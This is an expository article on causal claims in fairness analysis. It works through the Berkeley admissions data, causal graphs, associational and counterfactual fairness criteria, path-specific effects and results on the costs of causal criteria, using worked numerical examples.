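# Causal Claims in Fairness Analysis: What They Assume and How They Can Be Challenged

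## Background: from a measured disparity to a causal claim

A fairness audit examines whether a decision process, human or automated, treats groups or individuals unfairly. Auditors of hiring, lending, policing or university admissions usually start from a disparity, which is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, with no claim about why it exists. The groups differ in some protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or religion on which the law or the auditor forbids discrimination. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Humility* that a statistical measure needs no account of how a difference arose. For the same reason, it cannot establish whether the difference comes from discrimination, earlier disadvantage, measurement error or a legitimate difference in qualifications. Each of these explanations is a causal claim, and the auditor's verdict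 depends on which is right.

### The Berkeley admissions data

The standard example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley. In the fall of 1973, the university's 101 departments admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated whether the university had discriminated in a 1975 paper in *Science*. Because individual departments chose whom to admit, they compared men with women within each department, and the gap mostly disappeared. According to *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021), a small bias in favor of women remained.

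The pattern is easy to see in the six largest departments.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and in the other two, C and E, the men's lead was only three or four points. Across all six, however, the men's rate was about 14 points higher because men and women applied to different departments. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page based on a statistics textbook, removes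 this imbalance by applying each department's admission rates for men and women to the same mix of applicants across departments, which gives overall rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in a whole population can vanish or change direction in its parts.

Bickel and his colleagues explained the overall gap by noting that women applied more often than men to departments that were "hard to get into". They compared admissions to a fishnet with two mesh sizes and applicants to fish of one size, so whether a fish gets through depends on which part of the net it swims toward. Zeitler reproduces this image in *Causality, AI and Ethics*. Bickel and his colleagues still found an injustice, but they attributed it to women's upbringing and schooling rather than to the admissions committees. In their view, that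 earlier treatment had "shunted" women toward fields that were crowded, poorly funded and short of good jobs.

Other explanations fit the same table. Retelling the case in *The Spectator*, Sutherland attributed the gap to "course preference" more than prejudice, but did not mention where the preferences came from. Some departments may have driven women away through hostile advertising, a reputation for treating women badly or lower pay for female graduate students. In the data, those women would appear to have preferred other departments. The women who did apply to male-dominated departments may also have been stronger candidates than the men, since a woman needed unusual commitment to apply at all. Equal admission rates would then be a sign of discrimination, because a fair committee would have admitted women at a higher rate. The records cover only sex, department and decision, not qualifications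 or what happened before people applied, so further analysis of the table cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Drawing the explanations as causal graphs

Researchers make such differences explicit with causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. In the usual graph for Berkeley, A is the applicant's sex, M is the department and Ŷ is the decision (the hat distinguishes a decision or prediction from the true outcome, Y). The graph has three arrows: A → M, because men and women applied to different departments; M → Ŷ, because departments differed in how many they admitted; and A → Ŷ, for any difference in how a committee treated men and women who had applied to the same department. Some scholars object that sex is not a separable cause and that no arrow should start from it, but researchers usually set that objection aside.

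Department is a mediator in this graph, meaning a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Bickel and his colleagues found no sign of a direct arrow from sex to decision that favored men, and they judged that the committees were not to blame for the route through department. Data bear on the first claim, but the second requires more than data, because the arrow from sex to department (A → M) is drawn the same way whether it represents free preference, socialization or a department that drove women away.

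A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and an unobserved term U:

A = f₁(U₁)

M = f₂(A, U₂)

Ŷ = f₃(A, M, U₃)

An analyst can use these equations to represent an intervention by replacing one equation with a fixed value and leaving the others unchanged. For example, to ask what would happen if everyone applied to department C, the analyst replaces the equation for M with M = C, written do(M = C). The resulting admission rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | do(M = C)), can differ from the observed rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | M = C), because the people who chose department C may be unlike everyone else. Formal causal criteria of fairness are conditions on hypothetical quantities like this one.

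All of this assumes that the three unobserved terms are independent of one another. The statistician William Kruskal challenged that assumption in an exchange with Bickel. He argued that an applicant's state of residence might influence both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Residence would then be a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause (department) and the outcome (admission). *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) suggests department-specific technical skills as another possible confounder.

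A confounder of this kind undermines the comparison within departments, because department is now a collider, meaning a common effect of two variables, here sex and residence. Selecting cases on a collider can create a false association between its causes. Suppose half of a department's male applicants are Californian, while all of its female applicants are. The department admits 60% of the Californian men, 20% of the other men and 40% of the women. Men and women are both admitted at a rate of 40%, so the department appears to treat them equally, yet a Californian woman's chance of admission is 20 points lower than a Californian man's. This can happen even if sex and residence are unrelated among applicants to the university as a whole.

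Bhadane and colleagues found that, if department and decision may share a hidden common cause, the Berkeley data are compatible both with models in which sex has a direct effect on admission and with a model in which it has none. They therefore called fairness "undecidable" in this case. They also reproduce a formula for the smallest and largest direct effect that a given set of admission figures permits. Under this formula, being a woman could lower the chance of admission to department A in the table above by as much as 84 percentage points or raise it by as much as 80. The range is so wide because the effect concerns what department A would have done had everyone applied there, and about 94% of the women and 69% of the men in the table applied elsewhere.

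### Three criteria that need no causal model

Many audits avoid causal models and rely on associational criteria, which are fairness tests that depend only on the observed joint distribution of attributes, decisions and outcomes. Three dominate the literature. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) sets them out in the notation above, where Y is the true state a decision-maker tries to predict, such as whether a borrower will default.

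Equal decision rates, or demographic parity, requires that each group receive the favorable decision equally often:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′)

Equal error rates, or equalized odds, requires that people whose true outcome is the same receive a given decision equally often, whatever their group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equal outcome rates at the same score, or calibration, reverses the conditioning. Among people with the same score, the true outcome must be equally common in each group:

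P(Y = 1 | A = a, Ŷ = s) = P(Y = 1 | A = a′, Ŷ = s), for every score s

At Berkeley, an auditor can check only whether decision rates are equal, and for the university as a whole they are not. The other criteria require a true outcome, such as whether an applicant would have finished the degree, which nobody can observe for rejected applicants.

The tension between these criteria became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will re-offend. As Loftus and colleagues recount, the news organization ProPublica showed that the score violated equal error rates and accused its maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination. Northpointe answered that the score was calibrated and therefore did not discriminate. Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova then proved that no score can satisfy both criteria except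 in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups that re-offend at the same rate.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group will re-offend, and 20 of the 100 in another. A test flags 80% of future re-offenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, so its error rates match. In the first group, it flags 40 future re-offenders and 10 other people, so 80% of those flagged go on to re-offend. In the second, it flags 16 future re-offenders and 16 others, so 50% of those flagged do. A flag therefore indicates a higher risk of re-offending in the first group, and adjusting the test to remove that difference would make its error rates unequal.

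Choosing between the criteria therefore takes an argument about what fairness requires, and meeting the chosen criterion would still not guarantee that a score is unbiased. Loftus and colleagues note that the recorded outcome Y may itself be biased, for example if police are quicker to decide that members of a minority have broken their parole. A score can have equal error rates, or be perfectly calibrated, against such a record and still pass the bias on. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly criticizes audits that report a single disparity figure, because they cannot distinguish unjustifiable bias from a difference that legitimate, task-relevant features explain. To draw that distinction, an auditor has to explain how the difference came about.

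### Two meanings of "control"

Arguments about how a difference came about often depend on the word "control", which has two unrelated meanings. In statistics, controlling for a variable means comparing only cases with the same value of that variable, either directly or by regression. Bickel and his colleagues, for example, controlled for department. In moral and political argument, control means the extent to which a person could have chosen or changed an attribute.

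Whether to control for a variable depends on its place in the causal graph. *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police* (Weinberger, 2023) illustrates this with a medical example from Simpson's 1951 paper. Half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated, which suggests that the treatment is useless. But within each sex, treated patients recover more often than untreated ones, at 61% against 57% for men and 44% against 40% for women. If sex affects recovery and merely happens to correlate with treatment, a doctor should compare within each sex and conclude that the treatment works. Now suppose that the same figures came from splitting patients by the level of a blood chemical through which the treatment acts. Controlling for this mediator would remove part of the effect the doctor wants to measure, so the doctor should use the pooled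 figures. Because the numbers are identical in both cases, choosing the right comparison requires knowledge from outside the table.

Loftus and colleagues endorse the common intuition that it is unfair for people to fare differently because of factors they could not influence. In the Berkeley case, they note that applicants had some say over which department to choose but none over the society they grew up in, including its expectations of women and the scarcity of female role models. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, traces much political disagreement about disparities to judgments about personal control. For example, an exam was fair if a student failed it out of laziness, but unfair if the student failed because of a bad teacher. People who generally favor one kind of explanation will tend to explain group disparities the same way.

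The two meanings of "control" are easy to confuse. When an analyst reports that the Berkeley gap disappears "after controlling for department", the result does not show that women's own choices explain the gap, though many readers will take it that way. The calculation would come out the same whether every woman had followed a lifelong interest or every woman had given up on engineering after a hostile open day. An analyst may also need to control for a variable that applicants did not choose. A 21-year-old applicant has had little influence over which state her family lives in, but residence still belongs in the analysis if Kruskal was right about it.

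### What makes a causal claim contestable

A causal claim is contestable when its author states the assumptions behind it so that others can dispute them, and when a successful dispute would change the conclusion. "The committees treated women fairly" states no assumptions for a critic to dispute. It becomes contestable once its author adds that it depends on three assumptions: no unrecorded factor influenced both department choice and admission, the men and women applying to a given department were equally qualified, and departments did nothing to deter women. Kruskal's objection is to the first assumption, and if it succeeds, the claim of fairness loses its support.

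It does not follow that the committees discriminated. Weinberger borrows the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of evidence against a belief. The first suggests that the belief is false, as when a weather app forecasts a dry day after a colleague has predicted rain. The second shows only that the original grounds for the belief were worthless. Learning that the colleague makes predictions at random, for example, removes the reason to expect rain but gives no reason to expect a dry day. Most challenges to a causal assumption are of this second kind, and they often leave the question open. Zanna and colleagues would have auditors report such results as they stand. They warn in particular against turning "no race-related causal pathway was identified under this specification" into the much stronger statement that race has no influence.

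Although someone can always propose a hidden factor, Zanna and colleagues do not treat every causal account as equally good. In their scheme, an auditor must take seriously the alternatives that are consistent with the empirical evidence and with what people already know about the setting, and must give a reason for excluding any of them. Several accounts of the Berkeley admissions fail this test. The decision came after the application, so it cannot have influenced the choice of department. A graph that leaves sex and department choice unconnected conflicts with the table, where half of the men and 7% of the women applied to departments A and B. The remaining accounts differ in what further evidence would support them. If departments drove women away, there should be evidence of it in their brochures, their stipend records or the recollections of women who considered applying. If the women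 who applied were better qualified than the men, they should have had better grades and test scores, and a critic who relies on that explanation should give the auditor those figures.

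## Mathematical analysis: associational and causal criteria of fairness

The Berkeley table leaves several explanations open, partly because it records so little about each applicant. Collecting more records does not always solve the problem, because two causal accounts can imply the same value for every statistic an auditor could calculate and still differ on whether a protected attribute affected anyone's outcome. No associational criterion can distinguish such accounts. A causal criterion, a fairness test that also depends on a model of what causes what, can distinguish them, but only with assumptions that the data may be unable to confirm.

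### Identical data, different causes

Suppose half the applicants for a job belong to a certain religion (A = 1) and half do not (A = 0). Of the members, 30% have a degree (X = 1), compared with 70% of the non-members. The employer hires every applicant with a degree and nobody else, so it hires 30% of the members and 70% of the non-members.

Perhaps religion influences education, because religious families discourage their children from going to university. The graph is then A → X → Ŷ, and education is a mediator. If everyone had grown up in the religion, 30% of applicants would have a degree and get the job, compared with 70% if nobody had. Membership therefore lowers the chance of getting the job by 40 percentage points.

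Education might instead influence religion, because some students give up their faith at university. The graph is then A ← X → Ŷ, and education is a confounder. Half of all applicants get a degree, and religion does not affect who does. Among graduates, 30% are members, compared with 70% of non-graduates. Religion has no effect on hiring, because changing an applicant's religion would not change whether they have a degree, and therefore would not change the decision.

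Both accounts produce the same population, in which 15% are members with a degree, 35% are members without one, 35% are non-members with a degree and 15% are non-members without one.

| | If religion influences education | If education influences religion |
|---|---|---|
| Observed hiring rate, members | 30% | 30% |
| Observed hiring rate, non-members | 70% | 70% |
| Hiring rate if everyone were a member | 30% | 50% |
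| Hiring rate if nobody were a member | 70% | 50% |
| Effect of membership | −40 points | 0 |

An associational criterion depends only on observed rates, so it gives the same result for both accounts. Demographic parity, for example, fails by 40 points in each. Controlling for education does not distinguish them either, because members and non-members with the same education fare equally in both. As in Simpson's medical example, whether it is right to compare people with the same education depends on the graph. A larger sample would only make the estimates of the same percentages more precise. Other data might help, such as each applicant's religion before university. The auditor cannot assume that religion came first, because roughly 20% to 40% of respondents in the US General Social Survey changed their reported religion at least once within four years.

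In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proved a similar result for scores such as those lenders use. They call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the score, the true outcome and the protected attribute, and they constructed two scenarios that no oblivious criterion can distinguish. In a lending version, the protected attribute A is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the true outcome Y is +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default.

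In the financial-record scenario, about 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. An applicant's financial record, X₂, reflects whether they will repay and is otherwise unrelated to their group, A. The most accurate score is R = A + X₂, which raises or lowers people's scores based on their group. In the wealth scenario, group is related to wealth, X₃, and the chance of repaying depends only on wealth. The most accurate score is R = X₃, which does not use group directly.

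In both scenarios, an applicant from the favored group with a score of 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying, and an applicant from the other group with a score of −1.5 has a 5% chance. In the financial-record scenario, the two have identical records (X₂ = −0.5) and their scores differ only because of their group, while in the wealth scenario, one of them is richer.

To prove that the scenarios match, split the joint distribution into three factors:

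P(A, R, Y) = P(A) × P(R | A) × P(Y | A, R)

The first factor is the same because each group makes up half the population. For the other two, write σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

- **P(R | A).** In the financial-record scenario, a person in group a repays with probability σ(2a), and X₂ is Y plus normally distributed noise. The score is therefore centered on a + 1 with probability σ(2a) and on a − 1 otherwise. Hardt and colleagues give wealth exactly this distribution in the other scenario.
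- **P(Y | A, R).** In the financial-record scenario, the log-odds of repaying start at 2a, and Bayes' rule adds 2X₂ for the record, which makes 2(a + X₂) = 2R. In the wealth scenario, the log-odds are 2X₃, which is also 2R.

All three factors are the same in both scenarios, so every criterion calculated from them is too. The score fails equalized odds in both, and the criterion favors R − A instead. This correction removes what looks like profiling in the financial-record scenario. In the wealth scenario, it adds a group adjustment to a score that had used only wealth, which Hardt and colleagues describe as a form of "corrective discrimination".

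*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses this pair of scenarios to prove a theorem about unresolved discrimination. In its framework, an analyst may label a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from the protected attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If the analyst accepts wealth as a basis for lending, the score in the wealth scenario has no unresolved discrimination. The score in the financial-record scenario does, because it depends directly on the group. Since the two scenarios produce identical data, no associational criterion can in general detect unresolved discrimination, even after the analyst has chosen the resolving variables.

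One weakness of the lending scenarios as evidence is that their graphs imply different patterns of independence and produce the same data only because the numbers make some associations cancel exactly. Researchers who infer graphs from data often assume that such cancellations do not occur (the faithfulness assumption), which would let them distinguish the two graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues answer that exact cancellations arise naturally in this field because designers tune predictors to be independent of protected attributes. The religion example avoids this problem because A → X and A ← X fit any set of percentages equally well.

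In work on educational testing, Suk (2026) likewise holds in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* that associational measures can detect a disparity but cannot uncover its mechanism, "even with unlimited data".

### Counterfactual fairness

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened to a given case had some variable been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a criterion on this idea. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, for a person with attribute a and other characteristics x, every possible prediction y and every alternative attribute a′,

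P(Ŷ(A ← a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ(A ← a′) is the prediction the structural causal model gives when A is set to a′. Both sides condition on the same real person. Changing A also changes everything it influences, so the calculation involves more than editing one entry on an application form.

Suppose that the employer sets a test with a pass mark of 55. Non-members of the religion average 60, members average 50, and one member scores 52. An auditor who believes that membership itself lowers everyone's score by 10 points might write

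Score = 60 − 10A + U

where U stands for everything else about the applicant. The counterfactual then takes three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the unobserved term from what happened. Since 52 = 60 − 10 + U, this applicant's U is 2.
2. **Action.** Replace A = 1 with A = 0.
3. **Prediction.** Recalculate with the same U. The score is 60 + 2 = 62, and the applicant passes.

A second auditor believes that membership lowers scores by only 2 points. The religion is common in regions with poor schools, and region influences both a person's religion and their score. This confounder explains the other 8 points of the gap. The equation becomes Score = V − 2A, where V covers regional schooling and everything else. Abduction gives V = 54, so without membership the applicant would have scored 54 and still failed.

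If nobody recorded the applicants' regions, both equations fit the scores. The auditors then agree about what happened but not about whether this applicant was rejected because of religion. The pass mark is not counterfactually fair under either equation, since even a 2-point effect would fail a member who scored 53 and would otherwise have scored 55, but which applicants have a complaint depends on the equation. Sensitivity analysis can show how strong a confounder would have to be to change a verdict like this.

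Knowing the average effect of membership is still not enough to determine its effect on one applicant. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) explains why, using normally distributed variables. To apply its argument to the test, let scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's score as a member and the same person's score as a non-member. If an applicant scored 52 as a member, their score as a non-member would have a mean of 60 + 2ρ and a standard deviation of 10√(1 − ρ²). If ρ = 1, the applicant would certainly have scored 62 as a non-member. If ρ = 0.5, the chance of passing as a non-member is 76%, and if ρ = 0, it is 69%. No experiment can reveal ρ, because nobody takes the test both as a member and as a non-member.

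Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with complete experimental data, and recommend treating them as provisional conjectures. They still prefer counterfactuals to average effects because opposite injustices can cancel out in an average. If a rule strongly favors half the members of a group because of their membership and strongly penalizes the other half for it, the average effect of membership may be zero. Anyone who denies that this happened is implicitly making a claim about individual counterfactuals.

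The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to base predictions only on variables that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly. These variables keep their values when the attribute changes, so the prediction stays the same. If the protected attribute is religion, hiring by degree is therefore counterfactually fair when education influences religion, but not when religion influences education.

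Leaving the protected attribute out of a prediction is not enough to make it fair. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents, which aggressive drivers cause more often. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. An insurer that prices by color alone overcharges people of that race. To remove the effect of race, the insurer needs to know each driver's race, so that it can calculate X − A = U and charge for aggressiveness only.

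The researchers tried the method on 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. They believed that race and sex influenced all of these variables, so they could not use any of them directly. One of their models inferred an unobserved quantity called "knowledge", and another used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The typical prediction errors were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that omitted only race and sex. To check for fairness, they generated counterfactual students from their own causal model. The standard models' predictions changed when a simulated student's race changed, but this is evidence that those models are unfair only if the causal model is right.

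Some critics doubt that counterfactual fairness captures fairness even when the causal model is right. Silva discusses an objection from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who imagine a disability that halves the time a student can study. They argue that a disabled applicant who qualifies for law school is probably exceptional, but counterfactual fairness could treat that person as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies by comparing two applicants with equal scores, only one of whom is disabled. If the disability can only lower scores, then without it the disabled applicant would have scored at least as high as the other. A predictor that rises with both the actual and the counterfactual score will therefore rank the disabled applicant at least as high. This answers the complaint about ranking, but the objection also concerns selection, because disabled people who apply differ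 from those who do not, and Silva agrees that causal models have to account for this difference.

Silva considers a different criticism stronger, namely that a candidate admitted on a counterfactual score still has to study with the disability and may fail. He answers that institutions should bear more of that risk, for example through public funds or easier transfers between programs.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

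Counterfactual fairness is a single test of an attribute's whole influence, but auditors often want to know how much of a disparity comes from each path. A direct effect runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through any mediator in the graph, while an indirect effect runs through mediators. A spurious effect is an association created by confounders, not an effect of the attribute.

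Suppose another employer hires 38% of members and 64% of non-members, a gap of 26 points. An applicant's chance of getting the job is 50%, plus 30 points for a degree, minus 10 points for belonging to the religion, and minus 20 points for living in a remote region. Religion influences education, and 40% of members have degrees compared with 60% of non-members. Region influences religion, and 70% of members live in remote regions compared with 20% of non-members.

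The gap closes in three steps. If the employer ignored religion, it would hire 48% of members. If members also had the degrees they would have had as non-members, it would hire 54%. The last 10 points, from 54% to 64%, reflect where members live.

The general version is Zhang and Bareinboim's causal explanation formula, which both *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) set out. Let Ŷ(a, M(a′)) be the decision a person would receive with attribute a and with mediators as they would have been under attribute a′. For members of the religion,

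Direct = P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = 48% − 38% = 10 points

Indirect = P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(0, M(0)) = 1 | A = 1) = 48% − 54% = −6 points

Spurious = P(Ŷ(0, M(0)) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = 54% − 64% = −10 points

Gap = Spurious + Indirect − Direct = −10 − 6 − 10 = −26 points

The direct effect has a minus sign because the formula measures what members would gain if direct discrimination stopped. The division is simple here because each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If a degree helped members less than non-members, the sizes of the direct and indirect effects would depend on which group was the baseline.

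In the earlier example of an employer who hires only graduates, religion has no direct effect on hiring, whichever way the arrow between religion and education points. The entire 40-point gap is indirect if religion influences education, and spurious if education influences religion.

People disagree about which effects count against a decision-maker. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives one definition of fairness that requires the direct, indirect and spurious effects all to be zero, and another that ignores spurious effects. Under the weaker definition, the 10 points for region would not count, because religion does not cause people to live there. But "spurious" describes only a path's position in the graph, so a spurious effect can still be unfair. For example, an employer could have started avoiding remote regions because members of the religion live there.

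### Permissible paths

A permissible path is a causal route from a protected attribute to the outcome that the analyst judges not to be discriminatory. Path-specific fairness restricts the counterfactual to the remaining, unfair paths, and requires that the decision stay the same when the attribute changes along those paths only.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with college admissions. In its graph, race influences educational opportunities, which influence test scores both directly and through academic preparation. A college might accept that better-prepared students score higher, but object to the direct path from opportunities to scores, which could represent test coaching or cultural bias in the test.

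Suppose that each unit of opportunity adds 3 points to a score through coaching and 5 points through preparation. An applicant has 2 units of opportunity, would have had 4 as a member of another racial group, and scores 60. The college admits people who score at least 70. Changing race along the coaching path alone adds 6 points, for a score of 66, and the applicant still fails. Changing it along both paths adds 16 points, for a score of 76, and the applicant gets in. Both calculations use the same causal model, and the choice between them depends on whether a college may hold poor preparation against someone whose race limited their schooling.

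Methods for enforcing path-specific fairness require the analyst to decide first which effects are unfair. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2018) corrects the variables that lie on unfair paths while retaining the fair information in them. *SPARC* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses data such as medical images, for which counterfactual distributions are too hard to estimate, and proves that a certain conditional independence is sufficient to remove the unfair effect.

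The labels that Kilbertus and colleagues use show this most plainly. Their test for unresolved discrimination takes what they call the skeptic's viewpoint, in which every path from the protected attribute is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. They also define a test from the opposite, "benevolent" viewpoint, which allows every path except those that run through a proxy. A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that, in the analyst's view, should not affect the prediction. Names and languages spoken at home are typical candidates. A predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to different values makes no difference to the distribution of predictions:

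P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

If religion influences education, the verdict on the employer who hires only graduates depends on how the auditor labels education. There is no unresolved discrimination if the auditor labels education as resolving, but there is if the auditor gives it no label. If the auditor labels it a proxy, there is proxy discrimination of the most extreme kind, since giving everyone a degree would raise the hiring rate to 100% and giving nobody one would lower it to zero. Three auditors who applied these different labels to the same structural causal model would agree on every observed rate, every effect of an intervention and every counterfactual, but would reach different verdicts. No calculation from the graph can therefore determine which paths are permissible.

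Kusner and colleagues make such a judgment about the Berkeley admissions case. They would accept the path through department if applicants controlled their choice of department, and would let free will override any cultural influences on that choice. A year later, Loftus and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, drew attention to those influences.

Evidence can still inform these judgments. If graduates do the job no better than other people, a degree is harder to defend as a resolving variable. A more detailed graph can also help, for example by separating the skills an applicant learned at university from the prestige of the certificate. In Suk's example from testing, the purpose of the decision guides the choice. A mathematics test is meant to measure mathematical ability, so a difference in scores that passes through ability is permissible, but a direct path from group to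 the answer on a particular question is a sign that the question is biased. Suk adds that the permissible paths need a normative justification as well as an accurate graph. Someone could accept using the test to measure ability and still object to a college using the scores to admit students.

Writers also disagree about what makes something a proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistical association, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term for cases in which a feature is useful for prediction because of its association with the protected characteristic. Under that definition, an auditor must establish why the feature predicts the outcome, which requires a further causal claim.

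After choosing a proxy, the analyst also needs a causal model to remove its influence. Suppose that living in a certain neighborhood lowers credit scores by 30 points, and belonging to an ethnic minority lowers them by 40 points for other reasons. The minority makes up 80% of that neighborhood and 20% of the rest of the city. Ignoring addresses would not remove the neighborhood's influence, because it has already affected the credit scores. The lender has to add 30 points to residents' scores. But the average score is 30 + 40 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 54 points lower in the neighborhood than in the rest of the city. A lender who relied on the averages would overcorrect, because ethnicity is a confounder of neighborhood and credit score. Kilbertus and colleagues give a general version of this warning.

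### What causal criteria cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues asked what admissions would look like at a college that accepted a causal criterion and had a correct model. They simulated 100,000 applicants from two racial groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities and therefore weaker preparation and lower test scores. The college could admit a fixed share of applicants and wanted both graduates and diversity. For each causal criterion, the researchers calculated the best policy that satisfied it. In every case, some other policy would have produced more graduates and a more diverse class.

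Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme consequence, since the only policy that satisfied it was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance, regardless of test score or race. Path-specific fairness had the same result when it prohibited only the path from opportunities to scores.

Suppose the applicant with the highest chance of admission has a 90% chance. The criterion requires this chance to stay at 90%, on average, if the applicant's race changes. Suppose also that a change of race could turn this applicant's test score into any score found in the other group. Then 90% must be a weighted average of the chances that people in the other group have at each possible score. None of those chances exceeds 90%, so their average can be 90% only if each of them is 90%. Everyone in the other group therefore has a 90% chance, and applying the criterion to the first group shows that everyone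 there must have a 90% chance too. If the college has places for only 20% of applicants, everyone's chance must instead be 20%.

Adding a characteristic that race does not influence only changes the basis of the lottery. If the college also knew applicants' ages, it could admit people by age, but it would still have to ignore their test scores.

A second theorem covers more criteria, including counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and again among those who would not. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies this criterion is "strongly Pareto dominated". This means that a broad class of decision-makers, including everyone who values graduation and gives diversity zero or positive weight, however large, would all prefer the same alternative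 policy. The theorem also applies to path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness.

Under an efficient policy, each group has its own cutoff, and the college admits everyone above it. Requiring equal admission rates among future graduates ties one group's cutoff to the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. The groups' admission rates among the other applicants would then be equal only by coincidence.

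The lottery result depends on how predictable the counterfactuals are. If changing race shifted everybody's score by the same amount, a high-scoring applicant could not become a low-scoring one, and the argument would fail. In the hiring test, if membership lowered everyone's score by exactly 10 points, pass marks of 45 for members and 55 for non-members would be counterfactually fair. The member who scored 52 would pass either way. If the effect varied from person to person, as it does when ρ is below 1, these pass marks would not be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard uniform effects as the exception in practice. Many structural models nevertheless assume them, because a fixed effect plus an individual error term is the easiest equation to write. An analyst who uses this equation can avoid the lottery result, but nobody can test the assumption of a uniform effect.

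Some versions of path-specific fairness compare applicants on only part of their records. The lottery theorem does not apply to these versions, although Nilforoshan and colleagues say the resulting policies are typically still dominated.

These results are a strong reason not to impose causal criteria as absolute constraints on a college that wants more graduates and more diversity. They have less force for someone who believes that each applicant is owed a decision free of racial influence whatever the consequences, because the theorem does not cover such decision-makers. The drawback is not unique to causal criteria, since the researchers prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds. Where the lottery theorem's conditions hold, every policy except a lottery fails the test, so a failure does not help an auditor tell a biased college from a careful one. The size of the effect along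 each path would be more informative.

### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness, a causal criterion, is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, an associational one. If the two always agreed, auditors could skip the causal model. They claim that every algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. They also compared three published algorithms for counterfactual fairness with two simple algorithms that preserve the order of individuals within each group. The simple algorithms were fairer, more accurate and more efficient on several data sets.

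Silva rejects the equivalence in both directions. A counterfactually fair predictor may use variables that the protected attribute does not influence, even if they are associated with it. For example, if education influences religion, the employer who hires only graduates satisfies counterfactual fairness while hiring 30% of members and 70% of non-members.

The converse fails because equal rates between groups do not determine what would have happened to any individual. Suppose the employer replaces each test score with its distance from the group average, measured in standard deviations. The member who scored 52 gets (52 − 50)/10 = 0.2. Adjusted scores now have the same distribution in both groups, so any pass mark satisfies demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness also requires that this applicant would have got 0.2 as a non-member, which means an original score of exactly 62. That is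 certain only if ρ = 1. For any smaller correlation, the counterfactual score could be higher or lower, and the adjusted score would change with it.

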